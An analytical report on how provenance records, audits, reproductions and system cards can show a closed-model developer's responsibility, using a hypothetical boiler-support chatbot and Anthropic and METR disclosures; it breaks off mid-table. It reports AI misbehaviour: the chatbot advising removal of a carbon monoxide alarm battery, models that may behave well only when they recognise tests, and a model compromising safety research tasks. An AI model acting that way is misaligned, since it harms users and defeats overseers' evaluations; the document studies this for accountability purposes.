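# Provenance, Audit Access and Reproducibility as Evidence of Developer Responsibility for Closed AI Models

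## What must be shown to hold a developer responsible

A closed AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, never leave the control of the company that trained it. Outsiders can use it only through that company's own product or its API, which lets other firms' software send text to the model and receive text back. The company that trains the model and decides how to release it is the developer. An organisation that builds the model into a product or service is the deployer, and one company can be both. When such a product harms someone, or behaves in a way its maker said it would not, a court, regulator or insurer has to work out what the developer is responsible for, while the developer holds most of the evidence about what happened.

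A hypothetical case shows why responsibility can be hard to assign. A company that sells and services gas boilers runs a support assistant on its website, built on another developer's closed model. A customer writes that her carbon monoxide alarm sounds whenever the heating comes on. The assistant replies that the alarm has probably reached the end of its life, that she can take the battery out for now, and that the shop stocks a replacement. She removes the battery and is hospitalized that night. The boiler company blames the model because it did not follow the company's written instruction to send every question about gas to the emergency line. The developer blames the boiler company, whose instructions also asked for fewer engineer call-outs and whose help pages, which the assistant searches before answering, include a long article on worn-out alarms.

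Real deployments have gone wrong in similar ways. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a health nonprofit's eating-disorder chatbot that gave a person with anorexia tips on cutting calories and was immediately shut down. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* cites the Air Canada case, in which a judge held the airline responsible for bad advice its chatbot had given a passenger. Such a ruling establishes the deployer's liability but not that of a separate developer, which is usually harder to prove.

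### What stands behind one answer

The customer saw a single reply, but several parts produced it, under the control of at least two companies.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Set what the model tends to produce for a given input | Developer | Developer |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the customer's message | Deployer; the developer may add its own | Each author; the developer also, if it logs requests |
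| Filters | Block or rewrite messages before or after the model handles them | Either company, often both | The filter's owner; others notice only its effects |
| Routing | Picks which model or version handles a request | Developer, inside its own service | Developer |
| Retrieval and tools | Fetch documents, look up orders, take actions | Deployer, sometimes through outside suppliers | Deployer and supplier |
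| Sampling settings | Set how far chance enters the choice of words | Deployer, within the developer's limits | Both |

Everything in the table except the weights belongs to the configuration. The same weights can give safe advice in one configuration and dangerous advice in another, and the parts interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an employee who tells a workplace mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response to match. A remark about a stressful day ends up as a formal report. Somebody who tested the language model alone would probably find little wrong with it, since its output fitted its input.

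The boiler company has the same problem with its prompt. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, notes that each organisation in the chain sees only the prompt text it added. If biased output appears, an organisation cannot tell whether its own text, someone else's or the combination caused it. But a developer that hosts its own model receives the deployer's prompt with every request and sends the deployer nothing comparable.

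### Three senses of responsibility

The two companies in the boiler case could argue for months without noticing that they mean different things by "responsible".

In the causal sense, a party is responsible if the harm would not have happened without something it did. Both companies easily pass that test, and so does whoever wrote the article about worn-out alarms. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), lay participants held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI system had played the leading part. This is evidence of how lay people judge, and a court may judge differently.

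A party can also be responsible in the sense that it owes an explanation. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses "accountability" for an arrangement in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which considers the account and may impose consequences. In this sense, the developer can owe the customer's lawyers or a safety regulator an account of how its model came to explain away a carbon monoxide alarm, before anybody knows whether the developer did something wrong.

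Legal liability is narrower. A party is liable when a particular rule attaches a consequence, usually payment, to what it did or failed to do. A company can be liable without being to blame if the rule imposes strict liability, and it can owe a full explanation even if it turns out not to be liable.

### Four facts, and who holds the evidence

Holding a developer liable usually requires proof of four facts, though strict liability rules can remove the need for some of them. Who must prove each fact depends on the applicable law.

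The claimant has to establish which snapshot, or fixed version of the model, acted and how it was configured at that minute. The product name is not enough, because the developer can change the model behind it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers can change AI systems without notifying the firms that deploy them. The customer has a screenshot, and the boiler company has its prompt and perhaps a copy of the conversation, but only the developer can say for certain which snapshot and which of its own filters handled the message. Courts can order a developer to hand over records, but the developer still prepares them. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a copyright case in which the court required OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified chat logs and accepted OpenAI's own de-identification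 tool.

Holding a developer responsible also requires showing what caused the behaviour. The boiler company can delete its line about call-outs, or take down the article on alarms, and see whether the advice changes, but it cannot swap the model's weights or switch off a filter it doesn't know about. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a downstream firm must explain its system's predictions but cannot probe the upstream model as it would its own. The firm has to build its explanation from those the upstream providers supply, and the result can become less and less reliable. Even full access would not always reveal a specific cause. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. The causal chain includes the design of the model's objective, its tendency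 to make things up and the decision to use it in a risky setting, none of which can be traced to a specific parameter or configuration decision.

Evidence of what a developer knew or could have foreseen is mostly in its internal records, such as test results, complaints, risk assessments and staff messages. *Operational Agency* (2026) likens a developer's logs and risk assessments to the internal documents that courts have long used to decide which hazards a manufacturer knew or could have known about. It argues that a developer that ignores warning signs it already has is in a weaker position than the operator in a tugboat case who had failed to acquire the means of knowing about a danger.

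Some evidence of foresight is public. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks to investors, and Allmendinger and colleagues compared those filings with 1,901 recorded AI incidents. In 852 of them, about 45%, a company involved had named that type of risk before the incident began. The rate was 58% where the company had provided the AI system and 24% where it had only deployed it. However, the matching was loose enough that a sentence as general as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count. Such a filing shows that a company had considered a type of harm, but is little evidence of whether it foresaw the particular one.

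The last thing to show is what the developer could have done instead, such as training the model differently, adding a filter, printing a warning, refusing to serve certain uses or acting faster on complaints. *Operational Agency* treats choices such as how robust the safeguards are and whether there is human oversight as concrete evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. Outsiders can make some comparisons with rivals' products, but it is the developer's own files that show which options it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them.

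The deployer can also hide evidence, since only the boiler company knows whether anyone there read the developer's warnings or tried the assistant on a gas question before launch. Some risks do not appear in anyone's records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using an AI system may not know its risks: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may be unaware of a risk it has created; or the risk arises only when the parts work together.

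Voluntary disclosure is a poor basis for a claim against a developer. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their securities filings. I think the point holds even though companies may disclose incidents elsewhere and the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

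Four kinds of evidence partly correct the imbalance. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its own tests, safeguards and risk judgements. The card is often the earliest statement an outsider can get of what the developer knew, but the developer chooses what goes into it. A provenance trail is the set of records that link an output to the exact model version, settings, inputs and people behind it. It can establish which system produced the output if someone kept the records at the time and no one has altered them since.

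In a reproduction, another party repeats the stated conditions and checks whether the behaviour appears at a similar rate. Anyone with an account can attempt this, but the service may have changed since the harm occurred. The result is mainly evidence about what caused the harm. In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. An audit can reveal internal test results and rejected safeguards if the auditor has access to them.

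### The many-hands problem

This evidence is of limited use if no single party can be held responsible. When many people together bring about an outcome, it may be impossible to attribute it to any one of them. Helen Nissenbaum applied this "many hands" problem to computer systems in 1996, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services have made it worse. In the older picture, a team, or a vendor that had assembled other people's components, shipped a finished product. Today an application calls services that other companies still run and control while the product is in use, and these companies together produce the result. The chain of services may differ from one request to the next, because the output of one service can determine which service receives the data next.

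Cobbe and colleagues point out that an actor generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. They call this limit the accountability horizon. The developer does not know all the settings in which customers will use its model, and the customers do not know how the developer trained and tested it. In many cases, therefore, nobody knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the overall risk. Contracts add to the problem because providers disclaim liability for what happens through their services while reserving the right to change or withdraw them at will. A small customer has to accept these terms or go elsewhere.

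Hilbert reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology, arguing that identifiable actors make the choices at each layer of an AI system, including its objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken after release. A court can ask of each layer whose conduct it was, whether that conduct caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility each party should bear. In Hilbert's example, a user mentions a school shooting and then asks a chatbot for a school's map and local gun shops, and the chatbot keeps searching the web. Responsibility shifts from the model's developer towards the company that designed the chat interface, because that company had cut the memory between turns and launched without safeguards.

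Hilbert's scheme gives a sensible first division of responsibility in the boiler case. The boiler company is responsible for the conflicting instructions and the help article. The developer is responsible for any general tendency of the model to let a sales-minded instruction override a danger sign, if that tendency was foreseeable. But the boiler company cannot see whether the model has such a tendency or whether the developer had seen it. Hilbert acknowledges this problem, listing supply chains of several companies and the opacity of models among the gaps that existing law has yet to close.

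How widely involvement in an AI system is spread across organisations is partly an empirical question. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. It describes resources and control as concentrated at the top of the chain, with use and risk spreading quickly at the bottom. The search started from 36 large model providers, so the map is bound to be densest around them. It also cannot show which organisations had a part in any given answer. The map is consistent with Cobbe and colleagues' point, which readers of the many-hands argument tend to overlook, that some actors are core to a chain while others barely affect the outcome, and that accountability should reflect that difference.

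With a closed model, many parties may have helped cause the boiler company's bad answer, but most of the records that would show what each contributed are in two places, and the developer holds the more important set. Providers also create some of the uncertainty themselves, because they write the contracts. A developer that reserves the right to change its model without notice is in a weak position to argue that nobody can tell which version was running.

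### Holding a developer to its claims

Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, takes a different approach to the problem of many hands. The paper addresses the "responsibility gap" in machine learning research, which arises because scientists work so far from where others apply their methods that they are hard to hold accountable for the harm. Kou proposes holding them accountable for what they wrote.

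It rests on a distinction between model performance replicability, which means getting the same performance in a replication study, and claim replicability, which means being able to make the same research claim. Either can hold without the other. In one of Kou's hypothetical cases, a misinformation detector with a reported accuracy of 95% reaches only 85% when others test it, but it still reduces the workload of human moderators, as claimed. In another, a model for distributing resources such as university places shows equal accuracy across racial groups every time, but the claim that using it makes decisions fairer is still open to all the same objections as before.

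The argument continues that people adopt a method because its authors claim that it reduces workload, improves fairness or works in the clinic, rather than because of a bare number. Most adopters cannot check such claims, and authors seldom support them well. Kou cites a review of one hundred leading papers, of which only two mentioned any possible negative impact. Yet the authors alone decide how to word a claim, what to leave out and which limits to state. When people rely on a claim that does not hold up and harm follows, the many-hands problem is therefore much easier to resolve. The excuse that models are unpredictable by nature also loses most of its force, because the authors could have made a more modest claim.

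Kou writes about scientists and their papers, but the argument is in one respect stronger when applied to companies. Kou takes seriously the objection that researchers may publish claims they do not fully believe, because bold errors can advance a field, and replies that this permission suits discussion among experts better than statements the public will act on. A developer's assurance to paying customers is a statement the public will act on. For example, a developer's system card might report that its model gave safe advice in 98 of 100 test conversations about household dangers, and conclude that the model was suitable for customer support. An outsider could reproduce the 98 exactly and still show that the conclusion was wrong by testing the model with ordinary company prompts and help pages in place.

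The argument is weaker in other respects. Kou grounds the scientist's duty in professional identity, and a corporation has no such identity to appeal to. Outsiders also cannot rerun a closed model without the developer's cooperation, or at least its continued service. The worst difficulty comes from Kou's own advice to qualify or drop shaky claims. A developer can protect itself by claiming very little, and a vaguer system card does not help the customer with the carbon monoxide alarm. A claimant can use claim replicability against a developer that promises too much, but if the developer stays silent, the claimant has to go back to what the developer knew and could have done.

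### What a repeatable failure leaves open

Suppose testers send the customer's message to the same assistant, in the same configuration, a thousand times, and it advises removing the battery in thirty runs. This would show that the reply was not a one-off, but not which part of the assistant produces it, what the developer knew at release, or whether any available change would have prevented it without ruining the assistant for ordinary questions. Both companies may have tested carefully, using the best methods of the time, and the danger may have come from a combination neither had reason to try. In that case, no one would be at fault, even though the failure is reproducible.

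Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker sets the odds but not the result of any particular throw. If a rare run of throws does damage, and the maker knew the odds and gave clear warning of them, responsibility may pass to the person who kept rolling. Repeated testing can measure the odds, but it cannot establish whether a warning was adequate or whether a safer die was available.

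Kou separates accountability from blame for a related reason: authors may have good grounds for rejecting blame and still be the right people to explain and correct a failed claim. A developer in the boiler case could likewise owe the customer an explanation and a repair for a failure that no court would call negligent.

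## Reading a system card as evidence

If the customer in the boiler case sues, her lawyer can read the developer's system card on the first day. A card mixes three kinds of statement, often within one paragraph, and each needs a different kind of support.

The earlier claim that the model gave safe advice in 98 of 100 test conversations is a measured result, and the transcripts could support it. "We tested the model for six weeks" describes a process, and staff records or a contract with a testing firm could support it, but it would be true whatever the tests found. "The risk of dangerous household advice is low" is a judgement. It needs an argument from the results to that conclusion, including reasons to think the tests would have caught the danger if it existed.

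A developer's judgement can be right even when the measurements in its system card barely support it, because the developer may have relied on something it kept out of the card.

### Taking one claim at a time

The reader should pick a single sentence from the card, decide what kind of statement it is, and then ask:

1. Which snapshot and configuration does the claim concern? The testers may have used an early snapshot, or one without the product's safeguards. Routing can also separate the test from the product. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to its Claude Opus 5.5 model to an older one, Opus 4.8. The newer model's cybersecurity scores therefore describe something that most of those requests never reach.
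2. What did the testers measure? A multiple-choice exam on laboratory protocols measures answers to exam questions. Somebody has to argue for the step from there to making a weapon.
3. Under what conditions? The prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget can all change a score.
4. With what uncertainty? If the 100 conversations were a random sample, 98 safe answers would fit a true rate anywhere from about 93% to more than 99%. At the lower end, the model fails one customer in fourteen.
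5. Who ran the test? The reader needs to know who chose the testers, who paid them, how long they had, and whether the developer could edit what they wrote.
6. What did the developer leave out? Tests that appeared in the previous card and have gone from this one deserve a question, as do averages published without the worst category.
7. What result would refute the claim? If no result could have done so, the claim gives a court nothing to test.

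The reader should also save a dated copy, because developers revise their cards. Anthropic corrected its account of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, in the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. It had stated that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set, but it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It also replaced the chart's scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

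### One model, one day, two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on September 3, 2026, reports that the new model scored 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into interactive environments, all of which humans can solve.

A harness is the software that presents each task to the model, tracks earlier steps and carries out the moves the model chooses. The foundation's Standard harness favours no developer, and the foundation treats its 62.7% score as the figure for comparing models. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which is the earlier material available to the model during a task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true of the higher score, from the Provider Adapter harness.

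Both numbers are accurate. A reader needs the 62.7% to compare Astra with a rival's model, and the 99.9% to judge how well it can do with OpenAI's own tools. A firm that reaches the model through the API and manages context with its own software may get neither score. If OpenAI quoted the higher score to that firm without naming the harness, the statement would be true but would still mislead the firm about the product.

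Developers have the opposite temptation on tests of dangerous abilities, where they want a low score. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured help with weapons, a developer could have honestly reported 62.7% while a user with better software had a far more capable model.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the pace of research

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) gives conclusions about severe risks in a few consecutive sentences. Three of them concern the pace of AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The summary cites external testing only for the conclusion about the pace of research.

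Anthropic writes that its own measurements show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its development work. This is a measured result with a number that could refute it, which makes it better than most such claims. The qualifiers make it harder to refute, because "sustained" excludes a month-long burst and "AI-attributable" excludes a speed-up from more computing power. The company can also change the threshold, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an "updated threshold" for the automation of AI research.

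This sentence concerns the company more than the model. The pace of Anthropic's research depends on every model its staff use, including unreleased ones, so no test of Opus 5.5 alone could show whether the sentence is true. The same paragraph of the card also says that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and tests of the model are relevant to that judgement.

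The external testing the company describes includes work by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. In its published summary, METR (2026) reports that it had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR worked unpaid, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no compensation for such work, though companies supply access and computing credit. METR drafted the text, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

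According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate gains over the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump. On long tasks, it saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These findings are decent support for the judgement about replacing researchers, but weaker support for the sentence about pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so the true figure could be 1.6 or 2.5. Anthropic called the external findings "consistent with" its determination, but they could have been consistent with the opposite determination too.

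Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided better evidence. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR and let it interview staff. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

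This does not refute the card as Anthropic worded it. If AI accounts for more than half, but not all, of the extra speed, the central estimate implies that AI alone multiplied the pace by between about 1.45 and 1.9, which is less than two. However, the upper part of METR's interval is well above two, and the index included unreleased models, one of which finished training in September or October.

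METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought it looked as though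 Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The research claim was probably defensible, but it was a close call, which a reader of the card's summary in September could not have known. In a dispute about what Anthropic knew, the private sentence about plausibly exceeding two would matter more than the public one.

The public cannot retrace METR's reasoning, either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would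 show other developers how to achieve it, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason is serious, but withholding this information also protects a commercial secret, as he acknowledged.

Statements like "our measures do not show" may carry less weight in future cards. Later that November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' AI R&D abilities were also getting harder to measure.

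### Two judgements without an outside test

Anthropic sorts models into capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 relates to making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 to making novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This claim rests partly on measurement, as the model "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 across a portfolio of evaluations. It also rests on Anthropic's judgement that certain weaknesses, which it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, still limit how far Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce human experts.

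The result for Opus 5.5 thus depends on another model's result, which the reader also has to check. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". The summary for Opus 5.5 omits that qualification. In it, Anthropic writes that the new model did not improve on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, which leaves open that it improved on others. The claim would be falsifiable if Anthropic stated how many weaknesses, or which ones, would have to disappear before its conclusion changed.

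Developers have good reasons to publish less here than elsewhere, since a detailed account of where a model fails at weapons work could help somebody fix the failures. An independent specialist could read the full results and attest to them, but the card's summary mentions no such specialist in its passage on this judgement. Anthropic does apply the expanded biological safeguards it uses for its Fable models, so its protection of the public does not rest entirely on having placed the model at the right level, though whether those safeguards work is a separate claim with its own tests.

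The misalignment claim is less directly tied to measurement. Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, and refers the reader to the August Risk Report, which assesses models that existed in the summer, before the release of Opus 5.5. The word "remains" also obscures an earlier change from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic recorded in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

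As one part of this judgement, Anthropic's Risk Report concludes that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Its headings give four arguments for this conclusion. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", experiments with deliberately bad training make it "somewhat unlikely", a review of the actual training also makes it "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment tests make it "unlikely".

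None of the four pieces of evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion alone, but together they can make a strong case if they are independent. If they could all miss the same problem, combining them adds little. Anthropic lists one possible problem of this kind among its limitations, saying that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would probably do well in the alignment tests, and earlier generations that did the same would have too.

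Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives the most prominence to the model's score on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, the best of any model so far. The system card's summary also reports a less favorable result, which the announcement omits. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. These results can both be right, since an audit of how a model conducts itself differs from a test of whether it helps a malicious user.

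The November publications still did not confirm either judgement. METR's pre-release work excluded alignment, and its review of the Risk Report covered only the section on automated research. Anthropic also names Frontier Design as an outside evaluator of Opus 5.5, but a reader would have to find out what Frontier Design tested before counting its work towards either judgement.

### What developers tend to leave out

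The gaps in the Opus 5.5 claims are common. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Two people scored most of the evaluations separately, all three researchers then settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

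Of the 23 criteria in the final comparison, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. The best-documented single test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. No report fully described elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model to do its best, and none stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. A reader of those reports could not have answered the third and seventh questions in the list above.

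One of their examples shows how a missing condition can mislead readers. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology experiments, using a format with one correct answer to choose, and found no improvement on its predecessor o1, with both at 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone who took the equal scores to mean equal ability would therefore have been wrong. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI was not concealing anything, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

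Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One human score came from a harder version of its test, so that comparison is rough, but a reader worried about weapons would still want to see it.

Reed and colleagues assessed only three reports, and they chose companies that were already among the most open. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. A claimant should check a card published in late 2026 before using their scores against it.

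In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of documents, 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine items, without judging how good the testing was. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the organisation selected the evaluators and who paid them.

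In their table, 17 of the 20 reports scored zero on integrity, including every report by METR, the British government's AI institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator. This should trouble anyone who trusts a report because it comes from outside. METR's note on the Opus 5.5 evaluation, which includes a statement about payment and editing rights, gives readers much of what those reports lacked.

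The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers far more than safety tests. It scores 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclosed about how they built their models, the models themselves and how the models are used. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average may be partly due to the researchers changing some indicators and adding companies. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happens to their models after release. The last gap matters most for responsibility, because complaints and patterns of use after release would alert a developer to a danger it had missed.

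### Bad news under a good headline

A developer can also disclose a result but make it easy to overlook. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made this complaint about Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

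Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. In tests by the British institute, which Anthropic reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers also found weaker protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and worse handling of self-harm. In their view, Anthropic disclosed these regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline, which was the clearest sign that it had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

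The same questions apply to the criticism. "Seven times" could mean a rise from 1 case in 1,000 to 7, or from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10, so readers need both rates to weigh it. Anthropic had also already answered part of the complaint in the card's summary pages, where it openly reports "some regressions" in responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. On attacks against agents, it describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models and places its scores between theirs on coding and computer-use safety tests. A model that scores between two predecessors is worse than one of them, so "broadly comparable" and "less effective" may describe much the same numbers.

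Anthropic writes that it had largely dealt with the weakness shown by the self-harm results by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat website, and that it was working on a fix in training. A company that built an assistant on the same model through the API, with its own system prompt, therefore could not assume that it had the fix. That company's lawyers could use Anthropic's statement as evidence that the developer knew of the weakness.

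Simula's researchers also object to a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This makes outside tests harder to interpret, since a poor result might come from the model or the safeguard. The researchers do not single Anthropic out on most points. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and they rated Anthropic above its competitors for the information it provides about rival models and about test material that had leaked into training.

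### How much a self-report is worth

None of this is a reason to dismiss what developers report. They have the unreleased variants, the internal data and the money for tests that outsiders could not run. They also publish unfavourable results. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports the low refusal rate and a decline in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and Anthropic's own card included the British finding about Mythos 5. A company that publishes a false statement may also face legal penalties. When METR saw the private evidence on automated research, it agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk, though it doubted the company's position on the warning threshold.

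The best numerical support comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It ran GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, on the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers, and compared its scores with the published ones. GPT-5 scored 84.5% in Epoch's test against a published 85.7%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 73.2% against 74.9%, and Grok 4 scored 87% against 87.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

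Seven of those scores were self-reported. The eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Six of the seven self-reporting developers gave a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average gap across all seven was a little over one point. With so few models, that could easily be luck. Epoch's own measurements had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a reported score would have had to exceed Epoch's by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The check is therefore good at ruling out gross exaggeration but would often miss a small boost from favorable settings.

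It supports the modest conclusion that large developers generally run standard tests competently and report the scores they get. Extending that conclusion to private safety tests is much riskier. Anyone with access to a model can download GPQA and run it, so a developer that invented a score would expect somebody to notice. With a private test, outsiders don't have the questions, and often don't have the model variant that was tested. The Opus 4 report, for instance, included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons but no sample questions, so Reed and colleagues could not tell whether it tested recall or planning.

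A developer's incentives also depend on the test. A developer wants a high score on GPQA and will work to get the best out of its model. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a high score can lead to delay, costly safeguards or a restricted release, so the developer benefits from not trying very hard. It can get a low score without falsifying anything by using a plain prompt, few attempts and no tools. If the card does not describe the elicitation, a reader cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer made little effort to elicit it.

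There is also no answer key for a judgement such as "low risk", as there is for GPQA, and Epoch's comparison covers no such judgements. A developer that has always reported its public benchmark results accurately has earned some trust in its calculations, but that record gives almost no evidence about whether its safety tests were hard enough or whether it drew the right conclusion from them.

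## Establishing which version and settings produced an output

A system card describes the snapshot the developer tested. It helps the customer in the boiler case only if her lawyer can show that the same snapshot, under similar settings, produced the advice to take the battery out of her alarm.

### Three kinds of provenance

A model's provenance is the data its developer trained it on, the base model it started from, and any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A deployment's provenance is the snapshot and configuration in use at a particular moment. An output's provenance is the series of steps that led from one message to one reply. A developer could document its training data perfectly and still be unable to say which filter handled a customer's message.

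Outsiders usually learn about a model's history, or its configuration on a given day, from the company itself. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, reportedly acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Such an admission can establish which base model a company started from, but not which behaviours came from the base model and which from later training. A claimant would need to know where a behaviour came from before deciding which company to pursue.

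xAI reportedly gave an explanation of the other sort in May 2025, when it blamed an unauthorised prompt change for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. To check such an explanation, an outsider would need dated copies of the prompt from before and after the change, the log of who made it, and tests showing that the old prompt did not produce the same behaviour. Even if the explanation is accurate, the company still has to account for how one person could change the prompt without approval.

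### What a record of one reply should contain

The table lists what an investigator would want to know about the reply in the boiler case. Like the case, the entries are hypothetical, and the last three columns assume that each company kept everything it could.

| Field | In the boiler case | Customer | Boiler company | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
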